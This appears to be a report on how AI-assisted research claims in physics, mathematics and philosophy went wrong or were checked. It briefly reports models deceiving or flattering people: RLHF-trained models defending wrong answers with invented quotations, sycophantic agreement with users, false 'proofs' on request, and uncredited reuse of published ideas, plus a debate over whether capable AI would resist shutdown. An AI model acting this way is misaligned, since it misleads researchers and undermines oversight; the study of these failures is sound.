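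## Published papers and announcements that went wrong

Unlike an error rate, a single case can show how a wrong or inflated claim gets past the people who are supposed to check it, if the claim, the checks and the authors' replies are all on record.

### A test for nonlinear quantum theories

In late 2025 the physicist Stephen Hsu published what he believed was the first research article in theoretical physics whose main idea came from an AI. It had passed peer review at Physics Letters B, and OpenAI executives cited it as evidence that their model GPT-5 could contribute original ideas.

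Hsu (2025), in *Relativistic Covariance and Nonlinear Quantum Mechanics*, asked whether nonlinear versions of quantum mechanics can be compatible with relativity. In quantum mechanics, an operator called the Hamiltonian determines how the state of a system changes. A theory is *linear* if the Hamiltonian doesn't depend on the state, as in standard quantum mechanics, and nonlinear if it does. Steven Weinberg explored nonlinear theories in the 1980s.

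Relativity has no single "now", so physicists can slice spacetime into successive moments in many ways, and their predictions shouldn't depend on the choice. Take two points x and y that are too far apart for light to pass between them. One can push a slice forward a little at x and then at y, or at y and then at x. Both orders end at the same slice, so both should give the same state:

[δ/δσ(x), δ/δσ(y)] |Ψ⟩ = 0

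Here |Ψ⟩ is the state, δ/δσ(x) is the rate at which it changes as the slice moves forward at x, and the square brackets stand for the difference between the two orders. The equation comes from an approach to quantum field theory that Sin-Itiro Tomonaga and Julian Schwinger developed. GPT-5 proposed using it to test nonlinear theories. For these theories the test has an extra term, because moving the slice forward at y changes the state, which may change the Hamiltonian at x.

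Hsu applied the test to three nonlinear theories. Weinberg's theory passed under an assumption that Hsu went on to reject. The other two failed, including one that David Kaplan and Surjeet Rajendran had designed so that no influence travels faster than light.

Jonathan Oppenheim, a physicist at University College London, compared these results with those for linear theories of the same shape. Oppenheim (2025), in *Nonlinear Quantum Mechanics and Artificial Intelligence*, found this pattern:

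| The Hamiltonian at x involves | Linear theory | Nonlinear theory |
|---|---|---|
| fields at x only | passes | passes (Weinberg) |
| fields elsewhere in space too | fails | fails |
| fields in the past of x too | fails | fails (Kaplan and Rajendran) |

The two results in each row are the same. The result depends on whether the Hamiltonian is *local*, meaning that its contribution at each point involves only the fields at that point, and not on whether the theory is nonlinear. The paper had therefore replaced a question about nonlinearity with one about locality.

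Nicolas Gisin and Joseph Polchinski identified the problem with Weinberg's theory some 35 years ago. It involves entanglement, which the test leaves out. In Oppenheim's example, Alice and Bob share a pair of particles whose spins are opposite but not yet definite. Bob's Hamiltonian contains a term proportional to the average spin of his particle, which is zero, so the term vanishes. If Alice now finds that her particle is spin-up, Bob's is spin-down, its average spin is −1, and the term switches on at once, however far away he is.

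Hsu's paper cites Gisin and Polchinski but still concludes that Weinberg's theory fails. The result in the theory's favor assumes *microcausality*, the rule that operations at distant points give the same result in either order, and Hsu argued that nonlinear evolution destroys microcausality. The physicist Nirmalya Kajuri points out in *AI's First Physics Paper* that Hsu's argument shows only that microcausality need not survive.

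Diósi (2026), in *Comment on "Relativistic covariance and nonlinear quantum mechanics"*, goes further and argues that Weinberg's theory passes the test outright. In his corrected analysis, the theory is compatible with relativity in the sense Hsu's paper meant, even though it allows faster-than-light influence. On his view, the test gave the right result and Hsu then overrode it. Oppenheim holds that the same theory violates relativity. The two critics disagree about the physics, but on either view the main conclusion of Hsu's paper doesn't follow.

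### How the paper got through

Hsu was an expert who had already published on the paper's subject, and he took more care than most authors. He used one model to generate each step and others to verify it, and repeated the cycle. He worked with GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen-Max, and added DeepSeek V3.1 and Grok-4 for the final rounds, according to The Decoder's *Physicist Steve Hsu publishes research built around a core idea*. He also warned that non-experts who used AI in frontier research would produce "large volumes of subtly incorrect output".

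A verifier of this kind is good at checking whether one equation follows from another, and most of the equations in the paper do. Oppenheim's objection concerns what the final equation measures. The problem appears only when someone applies the test to a linear theory with a nonlocal Hamiltonian, which also fails. All three of the paper's worked examples are nonlinear, so a model checking them line by line would not test such a theory.

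Part of the confusion may predate GPT-5's suggestion. The model made the suggestion while Hsu was quizzing it about one of his earlier papers, which showed that a nonlinear theory can entangle distant systems instantly. The new paper uses that result as evidence that nonlinearity destroys microcausality. Diósi objects that the theory in the earlier paper was already nonlocal, so the result has no bearing on a local theory such as Weinberg's.

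Without the referees' reports, nobody can say why peer review missed this, but Oppenheim also missed it on his first reading. In *We are in the era of Science Slop* (2025), a post on his blog superposer, he originally complained that the paper was unnecessary because Gisin and Polchinski had already answered the question, but he had "no reason to believe the paper is *wrong*". On 7 December, after a closer look, he added that the criterion has nothing to do with the problem it was meant to solve. If a specialist who was already hostile to the paper needed two attempts, a referee who spent only an afternoon on it could easily have missed the flaw. Oppenheim also gave the paper to GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, the leading models of the time, and none found the error until he pointed them to it.

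The referees may also not have known where the idea came from. Hsu writes in his blog post *Theoretical Physics with Generative AI* that the idea "originated de novo from GPT-5", but the acknowledgement in the journal paper describes the models' role as "primarily to check results, format latex, and explore related work".

Hsu replied to Oppenheim in the comments under the blog post, pointing out that Kaplan and Rajendran's theory fails the test and suggesting that the new conditions might be "more powerful than you think". His reply doesn't answer the objection about locality, though he may have written it before Oppenheim raised that objection. Kajuri gives a stronger form of the same defence, arguing that the nonlocality in Kaplan and Rajendran's theory is hidden in the way the Hamiltonian depends on the state, and that a test that exposes it is useful even if it can't catch every bad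 theory.

Kajuri also worries about a 1999 result by Charles Torre and Madhavan Varadarajan, who showed that evolution between arbitrary slices generally can't be represented in the usual mathematical framework. This might undermine the equation Hsu's paper starts from. In reply, Hsu correctly distinguished their obstacle, which concerns the accumulated change between two distant slices, from his condition, which concerns tiny pushes. The 1999 paper has more than 100 citations, but it had not appeared in GPT-5's output.

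### Ten Erdős problems that were already solved

In October 2025, an OpenAI announcement misdescribed mathematics that was itself sound. Staff had been using GPT-5 to search the literature for solutions to problems in Thomas Bloom's online database. eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* traces how the wording changed. An early post said the model had dealt with problem 339 "by realizing it had been solved 20 years ago". The mathematician Mark Sellke then reported finding solutions to ten problems that were "listed as open", with partial progress on eleven more. Kevin Weil, an OpenAI vice-president, described this as "solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems".

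The problems were listed as open, but Weil's post was wrong to call them "previously unsolved". GPT-5 had only found papers, unknown to Bloom, that already solved them. Bloom called the post "a dramatic misrepresentation". *Did OpenAI’s latest AI model solve famously difficult math problems?* (Nusca, 2025) reports that the post disappeared and that OpenAI staff who had amplified it apologised. Demis Hassabis, who runs the rival Google DeepMind, wrote "This is embarrassing."

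No proof checker could have caught this, because there was no new proof to check. Asking the person who maintained the list what his label meant would have revealed the mistake. Bloom also called the model's actual achievement, searching the literature, "already useful and impressive enough".

Seven months later, OpenAI did have a new result on an Erdős problem, a counterexample to the unit distance conjecture. This time it published outside experts' comments with the announcement. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* describes the result as the first AI proof that mathematics' top journal would probably have accepted from human authors. The October 2025 episode is therefore poor evidence about what models can do, but it shows how a claim can become exaggerated as colleagues repeat it.

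### Navier–Stokes with and without a force

OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result of September 2026 is correct. Mathematicians disagree about whether it answers the question they cared about.

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to a fluid:

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u − νΔu + ∇π = f

Here u is the velocity, π is the pressure, ν is the viscosity, and f is an outside force such as gravity. The fluid is incompressible. The problem is whether a flow that starts smoothly can reach infinite speed in finite time, which mathematicians call blowup.

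In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for a proof of any one of four statements about fluid flow. Statement A is that a fluid in infinite space with no outside force always stays smooth. Statement C is that some smooth starting flow, together with some smooth force, leads to a breakdown. B and D are the corresponding statements for a flow that repeats in space. A and C could both be true, because a fluid might stay smooth whenever no outside force acts on it and still break down under a suitable force. People usually treat them, though, as the two possible answers to one question.

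OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a proof of C and D. The fluid starts at rest, a smooth force acts on it, and a vortex spirals inwards, stretches and speeds up without limit while its total energy stays finite. OpenAI's models wrote the proof in 88 hours and formalised it in Lean in another 17. (Some lemmas in the Lean version differ from those in the paper, without affecting the theorem.)

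Anyone can write down an incompressible flow that blows up, compute the left-hand side of the equation, and call the result the force f. The flow then solves the equation by definition. Normally f blows up too, so this achieves nothing. The hard part, which OpenAI's construction does, is to design a flow whose terms become enormous but cancel so precisely that f stays smooth.

Luis Silvestre of the University of Chicago considers the Clay problem settled but says "the most important problem is unsolved". He and many others want to know whether a fluid can blow up through its own motion. Howlett's *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* quotes Diego Córdoba, who takes the opposite view that including an outside force "makes complete sense" because every known fluid is under one. Córdoba has a stake in the result, which builds on a forcing method he developed with Luis Martínez-Zoroa.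 But Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official problem, told Quanta Magazine for *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* that he was "thrilled that the problem was solved". The mathematicians Lei and Ren (2026) rewrote part of the proof in readable form in *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing*, and they call the proof a major advance.

Few experts had objected to statement C earlier because most assumed that any blowup would be the same with or without the force. Scientific American reports that they usually left the force out on that assumption.

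For constructions like OpenAI's, that assumption is wrong. Ten days after the announcement, Constantin, Ignatova and Vicol (2026) proved in *Regularity of asymptotically axisymmetric solutions to the 3D Navier-Stokes equations* that a flow with two features of OpenAI's construction cannot blow up if the force on it is *analytic*. The first feature is perfect rotational symmetry in a shrinking core around the potential blowup point. The second is that the flow's average around the axis grows within limits that differ by direction. An analytic function is one whose values in any small region determine its values everywhere. Zero force and uniform gravity are both analytic. A smooth function need not be, since it can be exactly zero throughout one region and rise smoothly from zero in the next.

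The first half of the proof shows that an analytic force makes the velocity analytic at every moment before the supposed blowup. Since the velocity is symmetric in the core, it must then be symmetric throughout the region. The rest of the paper shows that a fully symmetric flow within those growth limits stays regular.

Howlett reports that OpenAI's method "can never be extended to solve the full problem". That is right for any construction that has exact symmetry in the core and grows in the same way as OpenAI's, but the theorem doesn't cover constructions that lack either feature. Constantin and colleagues say they have not verified OpenAI's construction.

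The force is contrived in the sense that someone has to design it, but that doesn't settle whether forces that cause blowup are rare. *Density of Forces Producing Navier–Stokes Blowup* (2026) inserts a tiny copy of OpenAI's flow into other flows. Under a loose enough measure of the difference between two forces, every smooth force has others arbitrarily close to it that cause blowup. This is not true under stricter measures.

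Howlett also writes that the language model "found and exploited a loophole", but OpenAI's account doesn't support that. Its staff assigned A and B to some groups of agents and C and D to others, so the group that succeeded was answering the question it had been given. OpenAI's wording is easier to criticize. The first paragraph of its announcement describes a proof that the equations "can develop a singularity in finite time", but the announcement doesn't mention the force until several paragraphs later. A reader who stopped early would think statement A was false, when it is still open.

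Lean can't settle this dispute, because both sides accept the theorem. The Clay Institute's procedure may not settle it either, because it tests whether a proof of C is correct, and OpenAI has said it doesn't intend to claim the money. TVP World's *OpenAI claims AI solved a Millennium Prize math problem* explains that a solution must be published, survive two years of scrutiny and win general acceptance before the institute considers a prize.

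### An argument that someone had already published

Stephen Miller, a mathematician at Yeshiva University, read OpenAI's ten results on 3 August 2026, two days after their release. The opening chapter improves the best known limit on how densely equal balls can fill a space of very many dimensions. Mathematicians can prove such limits by constructing a function with special properties, called a Cohn–Elkies function. The paper studies these functions with the Mellin transform, a standard tool for rewriting a function in terms of powers, and presents this as its first new idea.

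In *Does the inability to perform simple literature/web searches really reflect "superhuman intelligence"?* (2026), Miller says that the idea in OpenAI's paper features prominently in a 2016 paper he wrote with a collaborator, which OpenAI didn't cite. The 2016 paper was the first hit in a web search for "Cohn Elkies Mellin Transform", until OpenAI's paper overtook it an hour later. Miller stopped reading OpenAI's paper after the second page, so he can't say how much else was missing. He doesn't dispute the theorem and says he is deeply impressed by it.

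Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* also reports a complaint about a second result, the construction of a group that is not "sofic", meaning that simpler groups can't approximate it in a certain way. Francesco Fournier-Facio of Cambridge and some colleagues found that the main step combines ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019. He thought OpenAI's mathematicians had done their best to give credit in the paper, and he blamed the publicity. In its original press release, OpenAI said that the problems had "seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade", but it later changed that sentence.

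A spokesperson told Scientific American that OpenAI takes responsibility for the correctness of the results, meets the standards expected of human mathematicians and would make small updates to the paper. Miller had not complained about correctness. The announcement also doesn't discuss credit for people whose published ideas the model may have used. OpenAI wrote there that attribution should "honestly reflect how a result was produced", but it was discussing how to divide credit between its staff and its model. By 16 August Miller had received no answer.

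Miller calls the omission plagiarism and told Scientific American that it looked deliberate. There is strong evidence of the omission but little evidence of intent. The model may have reproduced the idea from the 2016 paper in its training data without citing it, or it may have derived the idea independently. The finished text looks the same either way, and users may be unable to tell which happened, even by asking the model. In both cases, an author can search for the idea before calling it new, and Miller's search took one line.

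### A formula with independent checks

In February 2026 a group of physicists published a preprint that also depended on an idea from a model, and they had much better means of testing it. The preprint concerns gluons, the particles that carry the strong nuclear force. Physicists calculate the probability of a collision from a quantity called an amplitude. When one gluon spins one way relative to its motion and all the others spin the opposite way, the textbook argument gives an amplitude of zero at the simplest level of calculation. That argument assumes the gluons' momenta have no special alignment. The preprint identifies an alignment for which the amplitude isn't zero and gives a formula for the amplitude in that case.

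According to OpenAI's *GPT‑5.2 derives a new result in theoretical physics* (2026), the human authors calculated the amplitudes by hand for up to six gluons and got very long expressions. GPT-5.2 Pro simplified these, found a pattern and guessed a formula for any number of gluons. Another version of the model then worked for about 12 hours, reached the same formula and produced a proof.

A pattern that holds in the first few cases can fail later. If you mark points on a circle and join every pair with a straight line, the largest number of regions you can make inside the circle is 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 for one to five points, but 31 rather than 32 for six. The physicists therefore also showed that the formula satisfies the Berends–Giele recursion, a standard procedure for building amplitudes from those with fewer particles, and checked it against a known theorem about what happens when one particle's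 energy becomes very small.

These checks don't depend on whether anyone finds the model's reasoning convincing. A wrong formula would almost certainly have failed to satisfy the recursion. Hsu had no comparable equation to test his criterion against, and the closest thing to a known answer was Weinberg's theory, which Hsu's critics disagree about. The gluon paper also makes a limited claim and states exactly where the textbook argument stops applying. However, its five authors did the checks themselves. Two of them work for OpenAI, and the company chose the outside physicists whose praise it published.

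### From cases to rates

Each of these problems came to light because an unusually well-placed person looked. Bloom runs the database that OpenAI had misread, Miller had co-written the missing paper, and Oppenheim knew the earlier work and had a reason to read Hsu's paper closely, because Hsu had advertised it as a first. Such a reader would be unlikely to look at a less prominent paper whose author didn't say where the idea came from. The cases therefore show how these failures happen, but not how common they are.

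These cases also can't show which kind of failure is most common. A false theorem often disappears before it can cause a controversy, because Lean rejects it or the company withdraws it the next day, as OpenAI did with three manuscripts in October. No similar check catches a misleading description of a true theorem, so it is more likely to reach the news. The disputes over Erdős, Navier–Stokes and Miller's argument involved no false theorems, but that isn't enough to conclude that models now get the mathematics right and people go wrong in describing it.

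## Philosophical and conceptual arguments written with language models

Philosophers seldom agree on conclusions the way mathematicians agree on theorems, and there is far less evidence about how well language models do philosophy than about how well they do mathematics. The evidence is mainly one dataset of rated arguments, one set of decision theory questions, an experiment with a long-obsolete model, and the impressions of journal editors. *Coordinating the Philosophy Profession's Response to the Use of AI in Research* (Weinberg, 2026) reports that efforts to test and measure what AI can do in philosophical research were still under way in October. *From Text to Discovery* (2026), a review of language models across the disciplines, still relies on a study of GPT-3 in its philosophy section.

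Max Noichl of Utrecht University ran AI-detection software on recent papers and estimated that 12 per cent of the philosophy published in 2026 involved some AI assistance. He warns in Daily Nous' *How Much AI-Generated Text Is In Today's Philosophy Journals?* (2026) that the figure depends on the detector and on how many false positives one tolerates. The assistance may also have been no more than polishing sentences.

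### Telling Dennett from a model

For *Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher* (2023), researchers trained GPT-3 further on the works of the philosopher Daniel Dennett. They asked Dennett ten philosophical questions and collected four answers to each from the model, without picking the best ones. Participants then tried to identify Dennett's answer among the five. The 25 experts on his work were right 51 per cent of the time. Guessing would have given 20 per cent, and the researchers had expected 80. On two of the ten questions, the experts chose one of the model's answers more often than Dennett's.

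*From Text to Discovery* takes this as a sign that models can convincingly replicate philosophical reasoning. But the experiment tested only whether an answer sounded like Dennett, and nobody graded the arguments. A paragraph can use his vocabulary and attack his favourite targets without giving any reason to believe its conclusion.

### One published article and a dozen suspects

In July 2026 the journal *Philosophy & Public Affairs* knowingly published an article written mostly by Claude. Simon Goldstein of the University of Hong Kong supplied the thesis, narrowed the topic, developed some of the arguments, corrected errors and approved the drafts. In *Philosophy Journal Publishes Largely AI-Authored Article*, Goldstein compares his role to that of "a heavy-handed supervisor" writing with a PhD student. In the Swedish opinion piece *Borde filosofer använda mer AI?*, Svensson (2026) gives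 Goldstein too little credit by describing the article as entirely Claude's work. She also notes that he attached a report on how he and Claude had worked.

The article shows that a model under expert supervision can draft philosophy that a leading journal will publish. It provides little evidence of what the model can do alone, because Goldstein had already removed the errors he noticed. The editor also regarded the publication as an experiment, so the article may not have had to meet quite the usual standard.

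Editors report seeing much worse papers. Kenny Easwaran, who edits a philosophy journal, commented under Daily Nous' *If You Think You're Refereeing an AI-Written Submission, What Should You Do?* (2026) that he had received a dozen or so papers he suspected were AI-written, and only one seemed promising enough to send to a referee. Some set up a formalism with great care but never used it, and others never gave the argument they promised. About half seemed to claim that AI can't be a knower or give testimony. Daniel Greco, who also edits and referees, had seen papers that said very little over many pages, but none that both was good and looked AI-written.

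Both men say they would publish a good AI-written paper, so prejudice probably doesn't explain their verdicts. Selection bias might, because they can report only on papers that made them suspicious, and editors usually become suspicious when the writing is weak. If Noichl's estimate is anywhere near right, many AI-assisted papers get past editors unnoticed. Some of those are bad too. Leiter Reports' *Journal of Medical Ethics retracts article with fake AI-generated references* (2026) describes one that was published before an article in another journal exposed it.

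The *AI Philosophy Competition* will be a better-organised test. It invited essays that were primarily AI-generated, each with a report on how the entrant produced it. Its judges include David Chalmers, Hilary Greaves, Easwaran and Greco, and the organisers will announce results at the end of January. Entrants could submit up to three essays and presumably discarded many more, so the winners will show how good AI-written philosophy can get after human selection, but not how often an attempt is good.

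### Rating the argument and leaving the conclusion open

In *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026) rate objections to a stated position, because nobody can mark a model right or wrong on a question such as whether utilitarianism is true. Suppose Alice defends utilitarianism for cases where the total amount of good is finite, and Bob replies that the theory breaks down when the amount is infinite. Utilitarians and their critics can agree that Bob's objection doesn't address Alice's position, whatever its merits elsewhere.

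The dataset contains 951 such critiques of 442 positions, on subjects including AI safety, decision theory, ethics and politics. Models wrote about half of the critiques. Human raters scored each critique from 0 to 1 on several scales. *Centrality* measures how much the position depends on the point under attack, and *strength* measures how well the attack succeeds. Each critique also has scores for correctness, clarity, irrelevant material and focus on a single issue, as well as an overall score.

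One position in the dataset claims to derive a moral conclusion from purely factual premises:

1. Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie has a moral duty: he ought to marry Madeline.
2. Whatever Aunt Dahlia believes is true.
3. So Bertie does have that duty, and ought to marry her.

The objection in one critique, that premise 1 already contains an "ought", is mistaken because premise 1 only reports what someone believes. A person who thinks there are no moral obligations could accept it. The three raters gave the critique overall scores of 0, 0 and 0.05. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 gave it 0.9, with praise for finding the hidden moral content.

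The hidden moral premise is in line 2, which leads to the conclusion only if it implies that people ought to do whatever Aunt Dahlia thinks they ought to do. That is a sweeping moral claim. A second critique makes this point, and the raters scored it between 0.95 and 1. Opus 4 had accepted a familiar diagnosis that was applied to the wrong sentence. Cooper and colleagues call this a fairly typical failure, in which a model reaches a verdict without much thought. Showing models some worked examples first made them reason more thoroughly and prevented some of these mistakes.

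To compare models, the researchers took pairs of critiques of the same position and checked whether each model preferred the one Cooper had rated higher. Each error added a loss proportional to the gap between her two scores. Random guessing gave an average loss of 0.173. OpenAI's GPT-5 did best with 0.080, and Claude Opus 4.1 scored 0.090. Some small models did no better than chance. Newer and larger models generally did better, so skill at judging philosophical arguments seems to rise with general ability.

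Extra reasoning time made little difference, though it has helped models a lot in mathematics. With it, Opus 4.1 improved from 0.090 to 0.086, while Claude Sonnet 4 got worse, from 0.098 to 0.112. Both changes are small compared with the statistical uncertainty. The researchers suspect that developers train this kind of thinking on mathematics and code, where answers are easy to verify, and that the training doesn't carry over.

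Human raters also disagreed with each other, though less. On a measure that combines the various scores, Oesterheld differed from Cooper by an average of 0.139 across the 209 critiques they both rated, while GPT-5 differed from Cooper by 0.208 on the same kind of comparison. In a separate exercise, up to six people rated 52 critiques independently and then discussed them for seven or eight hours. Nearly all the large disagreements shrank to 0.3 or less, and only three remained large, one over what the text meant, one over how compelling a thought experiment was, and one over whether the position had already allowed for the objection.

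This is the best evidence so far that people can grade philosophical arguments with some consistency. Raters largely agreed about the strength of one critique even though they disagreed about whether its conclusion was right. But Cooper rated 946 of the 951 critiques, so a model's score mostly measures agreement with one person. The other raters were colleagues, and philosophers from a different tradition might disagree with all of them. The researchers also point out that the model-written critiques were disproportionately weak and often easy to recognise. A model could therefore score fairly well by marking down prose that sounds like a model's.

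The leading models in that comparison date from August 2025, and Cooper and colleagues thought these models were already getting close to expert performance. A small classroom study, *Counterargument for Critical Thinking as Judged by AI and Humans* (2026), found a less favourable result. A teacher, students and several models rated 35 counterarguments. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement, the models' agreement with the teacher was 0.33, or 0.17 for LLaMA. The students agreed with the teacher more closely than any model did.

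### Questions about Newcomb's problem

Decision theory lies between mathematics and philosophy, which makes it useful for testing language models. In 2024 Oesterheld, Cooper and others published *A dataset of questions on decision-theoretic reasoning in Newcomb-like problems*. In Newcomb's problem, a reliable predictor offers you two boxes. One contains $1,000. The other contains $1 million if the predictor expected you to take only that box, and nothing if it expected you to take both. Under causal decision theory, you should take both, since your choice can't change what is already inside. Under evidential decision theory, you should take only the second box, since people who do so usually get $1 million.

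The dataset separates *attitude* questions, on which decision theorists disagree, from *capability* questions, which have a right answer whichever theory one prefers. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026), a study of cooperation between models, reproduces some of the questions. One attitude question asks whether an agent should cooperate in a Prisoner's Dilemma with an exact copy of itself. One capability question asks whether Alice, who is about to face a version of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, should buy and wear a sleep mask.

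The answer to the mask question depends on how Alice makes decisions. Suppose she follows evidential decision theory. If she can see into the boxes, her choice gives her no new evidence about their contents, so she takes both, which gets her an extra $1,000 whatever she sees. The predictor foresees this and leaves the big box empty, so she ends up with $1,000. If she wears the mask, taking only the big box is good evidence that it is full. She takes only that box, the predictor foresees this, and she gets the million. A causal decision theorist would take both boxes with or without the mask, and so has no reason to pay for it.

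People who reject evidential decision theory can still check that reasoning, which makes it a test of ability. Oesterheld and colleagues found that models differed considerably in their attitudes, and that those with higher capability scores tended to favour the evidential theory. The models learned from overlapping texts, so their agreement is much weaker evidence for the theory than agreement among people who had thought about the question separately. The 2024 results cover models several generations old, so they can't show how well current ones do.

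*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* uses the same questions to measure how alike two models are. It counts how often they give the same answer, which would happen about 34 per cent of the time if they answered at random. This doesn't measure accuracy, since two models could agree on every question and both be wrong about Alice's mask.

### Why sounding right is weak evidence

Developers train chatbots partly through *reinforcement learning from human feedback*. People compare or rate a model's answers, and a second model learns to predict those judgments. Developers then train the first model to give answers that the second scores highly. An answer can score well because it is correct or because it seems correct to the raters.

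In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to train small models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. People then judged the results, with three minutes for each answer and ten for each program. Training raised approval by 6 to 14 percentage points, while correctness barely changed. In one question-answering set-up, the share of wrong answers that people approved rose from 41 to 65 per cent. The trained model had learned to defend wrong answers with selective or invented quotations and consistent but untrue arguments.

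The time limits were tight and the models were tiny by current standards, so the 65 per cent figure is not a good estimate for a philosopher reading carefully with a modern chatbot. But the same training could still make a model's conceptual arguments more convincing without making them more correct. Wen and colleagues could detect this problem only because their questions had known answers. Nobody could measure it in conceptual arguments, which have no answer key.

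Persuasion is easier to measure. *This House Debates AI* reports 100 formal debates in which Meta's Llama 3.1 beat experienced human debaters about half the time. More recent models do considerably better. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had AI systems and people argue for positions on British policy in text chats of about 14 minutes. The people included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues and spent about eight paid hours researching them. These debaters moved their chat partners' opinions by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, and the AI systems moved opinions by 4.6 points more.

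AI's advantage came from the number of claims it made, about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human length and speed, it made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. Across the groups in the study, the number of claims explained 89 per cent of the variation in persuasive effect, while the number of accurate claims explained 75 per cent. The share of false claims in a conversation had almost no correlation (0.05) with listeners' sense that the other side had made things up.

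These listeners were survey participants discussing public policy, whereas a specialist reading a paper has more time and knows the subject. The effects also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 when the researchers asked again five to ten months later. But a philosophy paper makes many claims from outside its reader's speciality, and in judging those the specialist is in much the same position as everyone else.

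The user's opinion can also distort the argument. In *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (2022), Perez and colleagues gave models a short biography of a user with known views and then asked for the model's opinion. The largest models matched the user's view on philosophical questions more than 90 per cent of the time. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma and colleagues found that chatbots commented more warmly on the same argument when told that the user liked it than when told that the user disliked it. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it flattered users too much, and partly blamed a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

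All these models are old, and developers have since worked on the problem, but GPT-5 still produced "proofs" of false theorems for users who asked for them. The effect is especially harmful in philosophy, where there may be no counterexample to show that a thesis is false. A philosopher who asks a model to strengthen an argument will get a stronger-looking argument whether or not the thesis is true, and could probably have got an equally fluent argument against the thesis by asking for that instead.

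Eric Schwitzgebel, who also worked on the Dennett experiment, argues in Daily Nous' *A Meta-Epistemological Reason for Rejecting AI-Written Philosophy* (2026) that human authorship is "evidence about evidence". If an expert chose the words, readers have some reason to think the argument is worth their time before they read it. They have less reason if the expert only approved a model's draft, because people approving a finished text accept approximate words where they would have looked for better ones if they had been writing.

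The philosopher Dale Miller replied that publication in a top journal is already such strong evidence of a paper's quality that it hardly matters who wrote it. That is fair as long as referees catch the mistakes that the author accepted without checking closely. Another commenter said that when a passage by a human author was hard to follow, he used to assume that it made sense and keep working at it. He doesn't have that confidence in Claude's drafts, so he can't tell whether the effort will be worthwhile.

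### A hidden assumption that people missed

Models learned many of their arguments from people, and people hide assumptions too. One well-known argument in alignment theory tries to show that very capable AI systems will pursue goals:

1. An agent that doesn't maximise expected utility can be led into a sure loss.
2. A very capable agent will avoid sure losses.
3. So a very capable agent will maximise expected utility.
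4. An agent that maximises expected utility pursues goals.
5. So a very capable agent will pursue goals.

An agent *maximises expected utility* if it acts as if every outcome x had a number u(x) and chooses the gamble with the highest average, Σ p(x)·u(x), where p(x) is the probability of x. The argument matters because an AI system with goals of its own might resist being switched off.

A good example supports premise 1. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), Steve Omohundro imagined someone whose preferences among three cities run in a circle. Such a person would pay for one taxi after another and end up back at the start with less money. Writers cite mathematical theorems to extend the point from circular preferences to every failure to maximise expected utility. The most famous theorem, by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, states that an agent's preferences fit some utility function if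 and only if they satisfy four conditions. One of these is *completeness*, which means that given any two options, the agent prefers one of them or values them equally.

The philosopher Elliott Thornley objected in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) that the cited theorems don't prove premise 1. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem assumes complete preferences and is not about losses. An agent can lack complete preferences without losing anything.

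Suppose an agent prefers a trip to Rome to the same trip with £10 less to spend, but has no preference between either of these and a trip to Oslo. The agent doesn't value Oslo and Rome equally, because then it would prefer Oslo to Rome with £10 less. No utility function fits these preferences, because it would have to give Oslo the same utility as both Rome trips, which have different utilities.

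Thornley points out that such an agent can avoid exploitation by never choosing anything worse than an option it has already turned down. Suppose it holds a ticket to Rome, and has no preference between Rome and Oslo or between Oslo and Rome minus £10. Without this rule, it might swap Rome for Oslo and then Oslo for Rome minus £10, losing £10 for nothing. The rule makes it refuse the second swap, because it has already given up Rome, so it goes to Oslo. It avoids the sure loss and still has no utility function, so premise 1 is false as stated.

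Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent defender of the original argument, replied by asking for an example of actual behaviour that is incoherent but doesn't lead to a loss. He has a point, because an observer who sees the agent go to Oslo can't distinguish it from one that likes Oslo best. The difference would only show over a range of possible offers.

John Wentworth and David Lorell gave a more constructive reply in *Why Not Subagents?* (2023). An agent with incomplete preferences resembles a committee whose members each have a veto. Suppose a coin toss decides which of two offers a two-member committee will receive. On heads, the first member gains 10 and the second loses 1. On tails, the second gains 10 and the first loses 1. If the members considered each offer separately, the one who stood to lose would veto it. If they agree beforehand to accept whichever offer comes, each gains 4.5 on average.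 A committee that makes enough agreements like this ends up with nearly complete preferences. This is a reason to expect incompleteness to shrink in some agents, but it needs further assumptions, for instance that the agent can foresee the offers and commit in advance, and it doesn't restore the theorem that premise 1 relied on.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, had attacked premise 4 in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (2018). Take any behaviour at all, such as a robot that twitches forever. Define a utility function over complete histories of the world:

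u(h) = 1 if the robot twitches at every moment of h, and 0 otherwise.

The twitching robot maximises this function perfectly. We can construct a function like this for any possible behaviour, so "maximises some utility function" rules nothing out, and doesn't imply that the robot wants power or will resist being switched off. The argument seems to work because "utility function" changes meaning between lines 3 and 4. In line 3 it can be any function, but line 4 is plausible only for functions that describe something we would recognise as a goal, such as having more money.

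One reply is to count an agent as pursuing a goal only if its utility function is much simpler to describe than its behaviour. This excludes the robot, whose function merely restates what it does. But the argument then needs the further premise that capable agents will have simple utility functions, which doesn't follow from their avoiding sure losses. Katja Grace argued in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021) that an agent that already cares about things in the world has reason to make its preferences consistent when it notices that they conflict. Her conclusion is weaker than line 5 and easier to defend. Shah himself thinks there are other reasons to expect AI systems with goals, including that people will build such systems because they find them useful.

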